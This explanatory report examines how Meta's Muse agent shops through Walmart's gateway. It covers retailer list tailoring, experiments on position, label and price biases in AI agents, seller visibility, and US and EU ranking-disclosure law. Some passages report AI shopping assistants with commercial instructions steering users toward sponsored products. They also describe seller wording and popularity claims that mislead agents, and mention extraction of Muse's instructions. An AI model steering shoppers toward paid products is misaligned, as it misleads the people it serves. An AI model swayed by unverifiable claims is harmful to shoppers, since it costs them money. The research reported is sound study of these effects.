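Using a customer's past orders will often help. If someone asks Muse for water filters, Walmart can use last year's order to return the ones that fit the customer's jug. Muse might otherwise have to ask for the model number. Past orders would also help with the weekly purchases that a Walmart executive, in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), talked of putting "on autopilot".

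But purchase history can also be misleading. For example, a landlord who has bought several basic kettles for rental apartments might now want a good one for home. Walmart's system might treat the earlier orders as a preference and return four kettles, all under $25. Muse would have no sign that anything was wrong and might reasonably conclude that Walmart sells mostly cheap kettles.

Muse could check the tailoring only if it saw either the purchase history or the list that Walmart would have sent to a customer with no history. The gateway withholds the wider history, and there is no indication that it offers an untailored list. The landlord could fix the problem by telling Muse what the kettle is for, so that Muse searches for more expensive models, but would first have to realize that the old orders might be affecting the results.

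### How much a missing product costs the shopper

An invented example separates the effect of Walmart's list from the effect of Muse's choice. In it, Walmart sells five kettles that would suit a shopper. Each kettle's value is the most the shopper would pay for it minus its price, so a $35 kettle has a value of $20 if the shopper would pay up to $55 for it.

| Value to the shopper after the price | Does Walmart return it? | Does Muse pick it? |
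|---|---|---|
| $20 | No | No |
| $17 | Yes | No |
| $15 | No | No |
| $12 | Yes | Yes |
| $8 | Yes | No |

The shopper ends up with a kettle worth $12 when Walmart sold one worth $20, a loss of $8. The best kettle on the list was worth $17, so Walmart's omission of the $20 kettle accounts for $3 of the loss. The other $5 comes from Muse picking the $12 kettle instead of the $17 one.

The same division works for any number of products. Let C be the best value in the whole catalog, L the best value on the returned list and M the value of the product that Muse picks:

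```
total loss = (C − L)  +  (L − M)
             omission    Muse's choice

        $8 = ($20 − $17) + ($17 − $12)
```

Neither part can be negative. The list comes from the catalog, so its best product can't be worth more than the catalog's best. Muse picks from the list, so its pick can't be worth more than the best product there.

If the list stays the same, a better agent can reduce only the second part. If Meta improved Muse until it always picked the best kettle it received, M would equal L and the $5 loss would disappear. The $3 loss would remain, because it comes from Walmart leaving out the $20 kettle. Searching again could raise L to $20 and remove that loss too, but only if Walmart's search returned the kettle the second time.

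The number of omitted products is a poor measure of the harm to the shopper. Walmart also left out the $15 kettle, but that didn't harm the shopper because the list already had a better one. A list of three products out of ten thousand could be perfect for a shopper if it included the best one.

A better list doesn't always help, either. If Walmart had returned the $20 kettle and Muse had still picked the $12 one, the shopper would have lost the same $8, but all of the loss would have been due to Muse's choice. If Walmart had returned only the $17 kettle, the shopper would have lost just $3, because Muse couldn't have picked a worse one. A short list can therefore protect a shopper from an agent's bad choice if the store has picked well.

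For a real order, Muse's records might show the kettles it received and the one it picked. Those records and some knowledge of the shopper's tastes would be enough to estimate the second part of the loss. Estimating the first part would also require knowing which kettles Walmart left out and what they were worth to that shopper.

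## How an AI agent picks from the list it is given

Once Walmart has returned a list, any further loss to the shopper depends on how Muse chooses from it. If Muse reliably finds the best of four kettles, their order doesn't matter. But if it tends to pick the first one listed, Walmart affects the purchase through the order of the list as well as its contents.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how Muse picks from a list, but researchers have tested other AI agents by giving them lists of products and changing one thing at a time.

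### How to measure a position effect

An agent shows a position effect when it chooses a product more or less often only because of the product's place in the list. Researchers test for this by keeping the products the same and shuffling their order. Without shuffling, an agent might often pick the first product because the store put the best one there.

Suppose a researcher shows an agent the same four kettles 400 times, in a new random order each time, so that each kettle lands in each place about 100 times. These invented results are for Kettle D:

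| Kettle D's place | Trials | Times the agent chose it | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Third | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Fourth | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The agent chose Kettle D 25 percentage points more often when it was listed first than when it was listed last. The kettle was the same throughout, so its quality can't explain the difference. Overall, the agent chose Kettle D in 160 of 400 trials, or 40%, while picking at random would give 25%, so it also favors the kettle for its quality.

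The same design can test the effects of prices and labels. The researcher keeps shuffling the kettles, adds $5 to Kettle D's price in a random half of the trials, and compares how often the agent chooses Kettle D at each price.

If a researcher tests an agent with only two products and alternates their order, an agent that always takes the first product will choose each one half the time, as would an agent with no preference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that looking only at the totals can therefore hide a strong position effect.

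### Shuffling eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock store with eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including mousepads, toothpaste and washing machines. In every trial they shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned labels such as "Sponsored". They then asked an agent to buy a good product for a typical person.

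In the main version, the agent worked from a screenshot of a page with two rows of four products. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three favored the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly favored the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two.

In a second version, the agent received a ranked list of product data as text, with no page or pictures. This is much closer to what Muse probably gets from the gateway. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each made 4,000 choices this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 800.

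To separate the effect of a product's place from everything else, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each product a score and turns the scores into chances:

```
score  = place + labels + price + rating + reviews
         + the product's own appeal

chance = e^score ÷ (the sum of e^score for all eight products)
```

For Claude Sonnet 4, first place added 2.01 to the score compared with last place. Since e^2.01 is about 7.5, first place multiplied a product's odds by 7.5. (Odds are the chance that the agent picks the product divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

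If the eight products were identical except for their places, an agent that ignored order would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The researchers' estimates imply these chances instead:

| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 6 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
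| 7 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 4% | 9% | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was steadily less likely to pick a product the further down the list it appeared. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first product and treated the rest much more evenly. Gemini's figures are less certain because it made fewer choices, but it clearly favored the third product over the last. A retailer couldn't use a single order to steer all three agents toward one product.

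People respond to position too. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites a study in which 348 shoppers chose from life-size pictures of store shelves. Moving a product to the center raised its share of choices from 7.7% to 9.0%. This increase is far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's difference between first and last place, but the comparison is rough because a shelf isn't a ranked list.

### Telling the agent to ignore the order

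Allouah and colleagues told the agents not to let a product's place in the text list influence them, but this helped only a little. Without the instruction, being first rather than last multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.9 for GPT-4.1. With it, the figures were 7.0 and 2.1.

Adding that the shopper was sensitive to price worked much better. Claude Sonnet 4's figure fell to about 3.2, and the first position no longer had an advantage with GPT-4.1. A definite preference gives the agent a basis for choosing other than position. Muse's choice may therefore depend less on the order of Walmart's list when a customer asks for the cheapest quiet kettle than when they ask for "a good kettle".

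### When offers arrive one after another

An agent can also favor the offer that arrives first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' AI agents dealt with the AI agents of businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

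All the models tended to accept the first proposal, so replying quickly gave businesses an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew.

Walmart's gateway probably returns its products together, so sellers don't compete to reply first. An agent's tendency to accept the first acceptable offer matters more for whether Muse searches again. An agent with that tendency may also accept the first acceptable list, even if a second search would have returned a better kettle.

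### Labels, ratings and prices

In the text version of the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, labels and ratings had large effects. The table starts with a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time and shows its new choice rate after one change:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the store | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
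| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 22.7% | 25.7% | 16.4% |

The decrease for Gemini with a sponsored label is small enough to be due to chance, but the label clearly made the other two models less likely to choose the product.

A sponsored place can still be worth buying, because the payment also moves the product up. Suppose eight products are otherwise equal and a seller pays to move one from last place to first, where it is labeled as sponsored. The researchers' estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it 18% of the time instead of 4%, but GPT-4.1 would choose it 6% of the time instead of 9%, so the seller would lose sales from GPT-4.1. If the store moved the product up without a label, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 would choose it 27% of the time.

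A store's own endorsement, such as "Overall Pick", had a stronger effect than any position in the list. An agent may reasonably treat the label as evidence of quality, but this relies on the store awarding it honestly. If Walmart sends a similar badge through the gateway, it could influence Muse more than the ranking does. The label's effect depended heavily on the request. When the request indicated that the shopper was sensitive to price, "Overall Pick" had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 and only a modest one on Claude Sonnet 4.

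All three models were more likely to pick cheaper products and those with more reviews. A 10% price increase cut a product's odds of being picked by about a fifth. When the agent had information that the shopper was sensitive to price, the same increase cut those odds by roughly half.

The agents also made some plain mistakes. In the screenshot version, they chose among products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to pick the higher-rated product 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 29% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked it. In a similar test with one cheaper product, agents sometimes dismissed the lower price as a display error or a temporary discount. They did much better with explicit requirements, and the newest models in the experiment almost never got a stated budget, color or brand wrong.

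### Rewording a product's description

Sellers can't set their place in Walmart's list, but they write their product titles. Allouah and colleagues tested how much rewriting a title could help a product. They first recorded an agent's choices over 200 shuffled trials, then picked one product and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title using only the product's real features. They repeated the same 200 trials with the new title.

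On average, the rewritten product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but the largest gains were over 20 points. One of these was for a mousepad whose new title put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front. Its share rose 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 but only about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, and the 2-point rise with Gemini could have been due to chance.

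Claims about popularity can influence an agent's choice more than tidier wording does. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested agents on shopping tasks with a correct answer. Adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered every model's accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

Buecheler and colleagues measured how strongly a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" sways an agent by finding the price increase that offsets it. They showed agents two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the claim to one. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If this happens when $100 headphones reach $112, the claim is worth 12% of the original price to the seller. They used price because the choice rate can't show how strong a claim is once the agent picks the product nearly every time.

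The 113,472 trials used seven models, most of them fairly old. When prices were equal, agents chose the product with the added wording at least 95% of the time in six of the tests. But the price increase that canceled this advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so claims that had looked equally strong differed widely in their effect.

Some of these claims are informative, since a kettle that 100,000 people have bought is more likely to be decent. But the agents in the test couldn't check them, and a shopper who relied on an agent could pay $21 more for the same headphones. On Walmart, rewording a title might also change whether the product reaches the agent, since Walmart's website search uses titles to find candidates.

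### How much depends on the model

Different models can choose very different products from the same list. When Allouah and colleagues offered each model the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one of them, a Fitbit, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. In *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose a cheaper three-star hotel over a four-star one regardless of which was listed first, while three smaller models always chose the four-star hotel. So even when a store controls the list, the agent's developer still has a good deal of influence over what the agent picks.

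A developer can also change an agent's choices without meaning to. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row of the page, and the final version favored the top. One Fitbit's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing about the watch or its competitors had changed.

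The three main models in that experiment are now old. Several tests from 2026 found weaker position effects, at least in some newer models:

- In two sets of tasks in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, changing the order altered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The older GPT-4o lost eight points in one set.
- In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose about equally often from every place in a randomly ordered list. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini had a modest preference for early places. People showed a stronger position effect than the AI agents did.

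Older models could be extremely sensitive to the order of their options. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyzes 27 runs in which models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B chose between two texts, including product descriptions. In the median run, order alone decided 40% of the choices.

These tests differ in more than the age of the models, so they don't establish that position effects are disappearing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that order mattered mainly when two options were close in value. That study tested economic choices rather than shopping, but its finding may explain why a test with a clear right answer would find a smaller effect than one with eight decent mousepads. None of the 2026 tests repeats the eight-product experiment on the newest models.

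List order is most likely to affect Muse's pick when the options are close, such as four suitable kettles at similar prices. A good search engine like Walmart's tends to return close options. A wrong pick then usually matters little to the shopper, because the kettles are nearly as good as each other, but it can matter a lot to sellers, since being listed second instead of first could lose one of them thousands of orders.

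Other biases also persist in some newer models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favor whatever supports an existing belief. The effect was 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and indistinguishable from zero for Claude Opus 5. Although the test didn't involve shopping, the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that Muse behaves like other recent models.

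### How far the results apply to Muse

None of these experiments tested Muse or Muse Spark, the model it ran on at launch. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most research of this kind sends queries written by researchers directly to a model rather than testing the app that customers use. An app adds its own instructions, memory and tools, any of which could change which product the model picks.

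Several of Muse's features should make the order of the list matter less. It may have information about the customer's budget and tastes, while the agents in the eight-product experiment had to guess what a typical person would like. It can search again or read reviews elsewhere. It also asks before it buys, so a customer who sees three kettles can overrule it. Asking helps less if Muse shows only one kettle or the customer approves whatever it suggests.

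Walmart's list also isn't in random order. If Walmart puts the most suitable kettle first, an agent that favors the first product will often choose well. That preference hurts the shopper when Walmart orders the list for another aim, such as revenue, or guesses wrong about what the shopper wants. The experiments show how much order can affect an agent's choice, but the harm depends on how well Walmart's order suits the shopper.

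PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a September test of Muse at launch. PYMNTS asked Muse to reorder toilet paper from Amazon, order a pizza and book a restaurant table, and Muse completed none of the three. The test doesn't show how Muse picks from a list of products, because it measured whether Muse could finish an errand and didn't involve Walmart's gateway.

Walmart and Meta could each measure Muse's position effect easily. Walmart could shuffle the products it sends for a small random share of searches and record which ones Muse adds to the cart. Meta could shuffle the products in Walmart's reply before Muse's language model reads them. If Meta shuffled every reply, no product would consistently benefit from its position in Walmart's order, but Muse would also lose any useful information in that order. There is no public sign that either company shuffles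 the products.

### What Meta says about how Muse selects products

Meta has said very little about how Muse compares products. In its launch statement, Meta said that Muse remembers what matters to a person and can act on details they mentioned only once, but didn't explain how Muse weighs price against ratings or whether the order of a store's list affects what Muse picks.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta published the first line of Muse's instructions: "Your purpose is to make your user's life better." That line is too general to determine whether Muse should prefer a $27.50 kettle rated 4.6 or a $39.99 one rated 4.7.

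According to PPC Land, Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code at launch, found that it could look for products in two ways, by browsing the web or by searching a catalog from Shopify, which provides software for online stores. This doesn't explain how Muse picks a product. The shopping instructions that Profound says it extracted do set rules for picking, but only for searches of the open web.

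### Whether Meta earns money from purchases

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview for Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* that Meta would eventually "take a very small cut of whatever the transaction is" when people shop with Muse. Businesses might pay that cut. ContentGrip's *Meta's Muse hints at a new marketing funnel*, citing CNBC, reports that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from purchases but hadn't settled on one. Neither Meta nor Walmart appears to have said whether Walmart pays anything for Muse's orders. Meta sells subscriptions to heavy Muse users for $20 or $100 a month.

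Meta's incentives would depend on how it was paid. If Meta took 2% of each sale, it would earn 80 cents from a $40 kettle and 56 cents from a $28 one. The small gain from Muse choosing the more expensive kettle might not be worth annoying a customer. If some stores paid a higher rate than others, Meta would also have a reason to send customers to those stores, even before Muse received Walmart's list.

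Experiments show that an assistant's commercial instructions can change what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book using an AI shopping assistant or an ordinary search page, and the researchers randomly selected which books were sponsored. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which reviews the work, 2,012 people took part, and an assistant that actively promoted the sponsored books got substantially more people to choose one than search placement did. People weren't clearly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so it's uncertain whether the persuasion left them worse off.

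Users may be able to protect themselves from some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favored sponsored products and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) stopped all of them from doing so. The request didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. There is no evidence that Muse has instructions to promote anything, and Meta says Muse contains no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

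### Whether shopping data reaches Meta's advertising system

Meta says Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data on their Muse machine, with Meta's advertising systems. If so, a customer who mentions a sleeping baby while shopping for a kettle shouldn't start seeing ads for baby products on Instagram because of it. Users can separately opt out of having their conversations used to train Meta's AI models.

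Meta is giving up valuable information by keeping this promise. It earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and PPC Land questions whether the separation will last because Muse could reveal so much about what people intend to buy. Meta plans to offer a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so users would rely less on trusting Meta to keep the promise.

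The promise covers data inside Muse, but Walmart also has a record of the order. Retailers that advertise on Facebook and Instagram can send Meta sales data to measure whether their ads worked. Meta didn't say in its launch statement what happens if data about a purchase Muse made reaches its advertising system this way.

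## What shoppers and sellers can see, and what the law requires stores to disclose

Walmart's Agent Profiles let customers look up what Muse bought and what it cost, and give them a good deal of control over an agent's spending. The profiles show very little about how Walmart selected the products that Muse compared.

### What an Agent Profile controls

Rijo reports that Walmart automatically creates a profile the first time an agent shops through the gateway. The company compares this to adding a cardholder to a credit card, where the account holder sets a limit, can check the spending, and can cancel the card.

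By default, customers must approve every order. They can instead let an agent buy up to a limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200). Rijo notes that Walmart doesn't specify whether the limit covers an order, a day or a month. With a $50 limit per order, an agent that mistakenly bought a $40 kettle every day would spend $1,200 in a 30-day month, whereas a $50 monthly limit would stop it after the first kettle.

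According to EconoTimes, Walmart may ask for another confirmation even when an order is within the limit. Walmart's detailed terms for agents give some idea of when, since they let Walmart require the customer's confirmation if an order goes beyond the customer's settings or if the customer's intent is unclear (林, 2026, *Walmart開放Muse代購，AI怎麼改變平台的競爭方式？*).

The spending limit probably matters less for Muse than for other agents. Walmart's terms let an agent check out by itself within the limit, but Meta wrote on November 23 that Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. A customer with a $100 limit at Walmart would still have to approve a $35 kettle in Muse.

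Customers can also delete an agent's profile. Сизов describes these controls as part of the November launch. The separate order record and Walmart's returns process help when Muse orders the wrong kettle, but are less useful when the kettle is decent and the customer never learns that Walmart sold a better one for the same price.

Walmart has promised to show agents the same prices as people. Customers can easily check this by comparing an item's price in the cart with its price on Walmart's site.

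The terms set some disclosure rules for agents. According to 林, an agent must follow the customer's preferences, clearly label any substitute it recommends, and give accurate prices, fees and delivery details. If a customer asks for Kettle A by name and Muse offers Kettle B, Muse must label Kettle B as a substitute. If the customer asks only for a quiet kettle, Muse has no substitute to label, whichever four kettles Walmart returns.

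### What a customer sees before approving

The approval step can give the customer a real choice. 林 describes a test in which Amanda Caswell, an editor at Tom's Guide, asked Muse to find a gift for her husband, who does a lot of yard work. Muse asked for her budget, then listed several products and stopped for her to review them. Her husband already owned some of them, which Caswell could spot much more easily than Meta or Walmart could.

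That is one journalist's test, so Muse may show other customers fewer options. Caswell could also reject only the products she saw. If Walmart's system had left out a better pair of garden shears, she could not have learned that from the list on her screen or her order history.

Meta's promised audit trail might show more than the order history does. If it stores Walmart's full replies, a customer could see, for example, that Walmart returned ten products and Muse showed only three.

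### What sellers can see

Manic wrote that sellers have "no view" into how Walmart ranks the list. For the website, Walmart's Seller Center, where marketplace sellers manage their listings, does show page views, sales and how often a visit leads to an order. Brands that advertise can also see how many times each ad appeared, its clicks, its cost and the sales that followed.

It isn't clear whether any of these figures include activity by agents. Muse can read about a kettle in a reply from the gateway without opening the kettle's page, so Walmart might not count a page view. Walmart knows which orders come from agents, because it separates them for customers. But there is no public sign that it shares this information with sellers, or reports how often a product appeared in lists for agents and in which position.

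An invented example shows what a seller would need. Suppose agents make 10,000 searches in a month that a seller's kettle could answer:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the kettle could answer | 10,000 | | Walmart |
| Walmart returns the kettle | 2,000 | 20% | Walmart and Meta |
| Muse suggests it to the customer | 300 | 15% | Meta |
| The customer buys it | 240 | 80% | Walmart, Meta and the seller |

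The seller has a record of the 240 orders, but may not be able to separate them from orders that people placed themselves. Suppose the number falls to 120 the next month. The seller can't tell from the number of orders alone whether Walmart returned the kettle in only 10% of the searches or Muse suggested it only 7.5% of the time. In the first case, the seller might need to add missing product data so that Walmart's search can find the kettle. In the second, the search is working as before, and the seller might do better to lower the price.

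Lost sales are even harder to measure. In many of the 8,000 searches where Walmart didn't return the kettle, the shopper would have bought something else even if it had. To estimate the loss, Walmart would have to return the kettle in a random share of those searches and count the extra orders.

Sellers can run a partial check by installing Muse, linking an ordinary Walmart account and asking for a product they sell, such as a kettle. If their kettle appears, they know Walmart returned it, but if it doesn't, they can't tell whether Walmart or Muse left it out. Another customer might also get a different answer. An invited developer could inspect Walmart's reply directly, but few sellers are likely to have that access.

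Manic's claim is therefore accurate about the ranking, though a little too strong if it means that sellers can't observe anything. Sellers can run occasional tests as customers, but they seem to lack regular data on how often agents receive their products.

No seller appears to have published an account of gaining or losing sales through Muse at Walmart. This is unsurprising because PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reported the connection only on November 24. Sales at that time of year are also a poor guide to Muse's effect, because Black Friday discounts can change a product's sales far more than a new shopping app does.

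There is also no public sign that a seller can keep its products off the gateway while still selling them on Walmart's website. A seller might want to do this if a product needs careful explanation. For example, a seller of replacement kettle lids might expect agents to order the wrong size and cause many returns. Removing the lids from Walmart entirely would prevent this, but would also end their sales on Walmart's website.

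Sellers have a similar problem with Walmart's own shopping assistant, Sparky. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Sparky turning a photo of a shopping list into a $64.21 cart and choosing the brand wherever the list didn't name one. Rijo asks how brands get into those picks. So even if Walmart closed the gateway to Muse, sellers would still face an AI assistant whose choices they can't easily explain.

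### Whether this differs from an ordinary store

Stores have always chosen which products to show shoppers. A supermarket decides which kettles to stock and which to put at eye level. Food makers often pay supermarkets slotting fees for shelf space, and the shelves aren't labeled to show this. Walmart's website also ranks products by a method that Walmart doesn't fully explain. If these practices are acceptable, one could reasonably question why Walmart should have to explain the list it sends to Muse.

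The objection is right that hidden ranking isn't new. Someone who reads Walmart's results page doesn't know why one kettle comes first either. But that person has several ways to get around the ranking:

| Action | On Walmart's results page | Through Muse |
|---|---|---|
| See products ranked lower | Scroll down or open the next page | Depends on how many Walmart returns and how many Muse shows |
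| Recognize a paid listing | Look for the "Sponsored" label | Depends on whether Walmart sends a label and Muse passes it on |
| Replace Walmart's order | Sort by price | Ask Muse to sort, but only among the products it received |
| Notice a product that interests them | Browse the page | Only if Muse shows it |

Sorting is the most important of these. A person who sorts by price replaces Walmart's ranking with their own, at least for the products that matched the search, and doesn't need to understand how Walmart's ranking works. A Muse user gets the same benefit only if the gateway's search tool offers sorting.

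These advantages are smaller in practice, because many people never scroll far or change the sort order. An agent may also make better use of the products it gets. According to 林's summary, a November 2026 report by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that agents could reduce the time and effort of searching and help people compare complicated products. That could push suppliers to improve their prices and quality. The report also warns that an agent's technical connection to a store can affect which products appear as options.

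A Muse user can also repeat the search on Walmart's website. This may well be worth ten minutes for a $900 washing machine, but checking every item in a weekly order of forty groceries would remove most of the reason for using an agent. The comparison with an ordinary store is therefore weaker for routine purchases that people leave to Muse than for expensive ones they check themselves.

### What US law requires

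No general federal law in the United States requires a store to explain how it ranks products. The main relevant law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, said in 1983 that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

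The FTC applied this test to search engines in a 2002 letter, which it updated in 2013. According to the 2013 letter, people usually expect a search engine to choose and rank ordinary results by relevance, not by payment from a third party. If payment affects a result, the search engine should therefore make clear that the result is an ad. The FTC sent the 2013 letter to general search engines and to ones that specialized in shopping, travel and local businesses. The letter is good evidence of what the FTC would consider deceptive, though it isn't a binding rule.

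The letter also covers new forms of search, such as voice assistants, which should disclose ads aloud if they read results aloud. The same reasoning suggests that a "Sponsored" label in Walmart's reply wouldn't be enough if Muse then recommended the kettle without mentioning the label, because the customer would have no way to know about the payment. It isn't settled whether the FTC would hold Walmart or Meta responsible. Stores also have a reason to leave the label out, since some agents tend to avoid sponsored products.

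In 2020, the FTC settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, over allegations that it told consumers its rankings were objective while selling places in them to companies. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. There is no evidence that Walmart sells places in its lists for agents and describes those lists as the best matches, but it could face a similar complaint if it did.

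The FTC's search guidance covers payment for placement, so it leaves a store free to rank products by many other factors. If Walmart moved up the kettles that earned it the most profit, the guidance wouldn't call for a label, because no outside company would have paid for the position. Walmart would take a greater legal risk if it also told customers that it ranked kettles only by quality.

Other American laws cover related subjects. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers and disclose details about the larger ones. This can help a shopper find out who sold a product, but not why Walmart's search returned it. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It doesn't apply when a store uses that data only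 to choose which products to show.

### What EU law requires

The European Union requires much more explanation. Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that sell through online marketplaces. A marketplace has to state in its terms the main factors that determine ranking and why they matter more than others, but it doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If sellers can pay for a better position, the terms also have to explain how that works.

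The regulation defines ranking as the prominence a marketplace gives to products, "irrespective of the technological means" used to communicate that prominence. A list that a server sends to an agent would probably count as ranking, even if no person saw it as a page.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation, including the ranking rules, as part of a plan to simplify digital law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve the repeal, and the regulation still appears to be in force.

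Directive 2019/2161 amended older consumer laws to protect shoppers, and its rules have applied since May 2022. A company that lets people search for products from different sellers must explain the main ranking factors and their relative importance. The explanation must be easy to reach from the results page. This duty doesn't apply to a store that sells only its own goods. A separate provision requires companies to disclose clearly when a search result is paid for.

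These rules fit agents imperfectly. The explanation is supposed to be easy to reach from the results page, but if Muse reads the results, the customer never opens that page. A store could send a link to the explanation with every reply, but the customer would see it only if Muse passed it on.

The Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. Platforms have to explain the main factors in their recommender systems, including systems that order search results, and any options users have for changing those factors. They also have to label ads. The act has exemptions for small companies.

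Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them as very large. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user. They must also pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to some data. A version without profiling would let the landlord described earlier compare tailored results with untailored ones.

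| What someone might want to find out | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a seller paid for a product's position | Yes, when hiding it would mislead shoppers | Yes |
| The main factors in the ranking | No | Yes, for marketplaces |
| What the results would be without profiling | No | Only on the largest platforms |
| Why a search left out a particular product | No | Generally no |

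Even in the EU, a seller therefore gets an explanation of how the system works in general, but not of a particular result. The seller might learn that price, delivery speed and relevance are the main factors, but not which of them kept its kettle off a particular list. Companies can also meet the duty with fairly general wording. The explanation would still show whether sellers can pay for a position in Walmart's gateway and whether purchase history is one of the main factors, both of which are still unknown.

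### Which rules could apply to Muse

The EU's rules had little practical importance for Muse until Meta extended it to the EU in December.

The change affects Meta more than Walmart. Walmart has no retail business in the EU, and Regulation 2019/1150 applies only when the seller is based in the EU and the consumers are there too. It wouldn't cover a French company that sells kettles to Americans through Walmart's marketplace. American law, chiefly Section 5, therefore applies when an American uses Muse at Walmart. Canada's Competition Act likewise bans misleading claims that promote a product, but doesn't require stores to explain their rankings.

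Meta now offers Europeans Muse, an agent that searches the web for products from many sellers. Under Directive 2019/2161, a search can start with a keyword, a phrase "or other input", which could easily include a message to Muse. If so, Meta would have to explain the main factors Muse uses to rank products for European users. Regulation 2019/1150 might impose a similar duty if Muse's web search counts as an online search engine.

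The Digital Services Act applies less clearly to Muse. Its rules on recommender systems cover platforms that store information from users and distribute it to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks, whereas Muse answers one person at a time, in private. No court appears to have decided how any of these laws apply to a shopping agent.

If Meta published an explanation for Europe, Americans could read it too. It would help them understand how Muse compares products, though Meta might use different rules in each market. It wouldn't explain how Walmart selects the products that Muse receives.

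### How an outside audit could work

Researchers could learn a good deal about Walmart's lists without seeing its ranking code by running the same searches through the gateway and the website, using accounts with and without purchase history, and comparing the results.

The accounts need to be as similar as possible. The researchers could open pairs of new accounts with delivery addresses in the same neighborhood, then pick one account in each pair at random to buy several cheap kettles. If they recruited existing customers instead, those with long purchase histories might also differ from the others in age, income or where they live, which could affect the results.

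Each search would use the same wording and run at about the same time, because stock and prices change during the day. The researchers would also run every search twice under the same conditions. If two identical searches share only 85% of their products, an 83% overlap between the gateway and the website is weak evidence of a real difference.

| Comparison | What a clear difference would show |
|---|---|
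| Gateway and website, both with new accounts | Walmart selects or ranks products differently for agents |
| New account and account with history, both on the gateway | Purchase history changes what agents receive |
| New account and account with history, both on the website | Purchase history changes what people see |
| Effect of history on the gateway and on the website | Walmart tailors one of them more than the other |

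For the first comparison, the researchers would use only the website's ordinary results, not its labeled ads. They should also compare the same number of products from each source, because a website page with forty kettles will contain many that a list of four does not, even if both use the same ranking.

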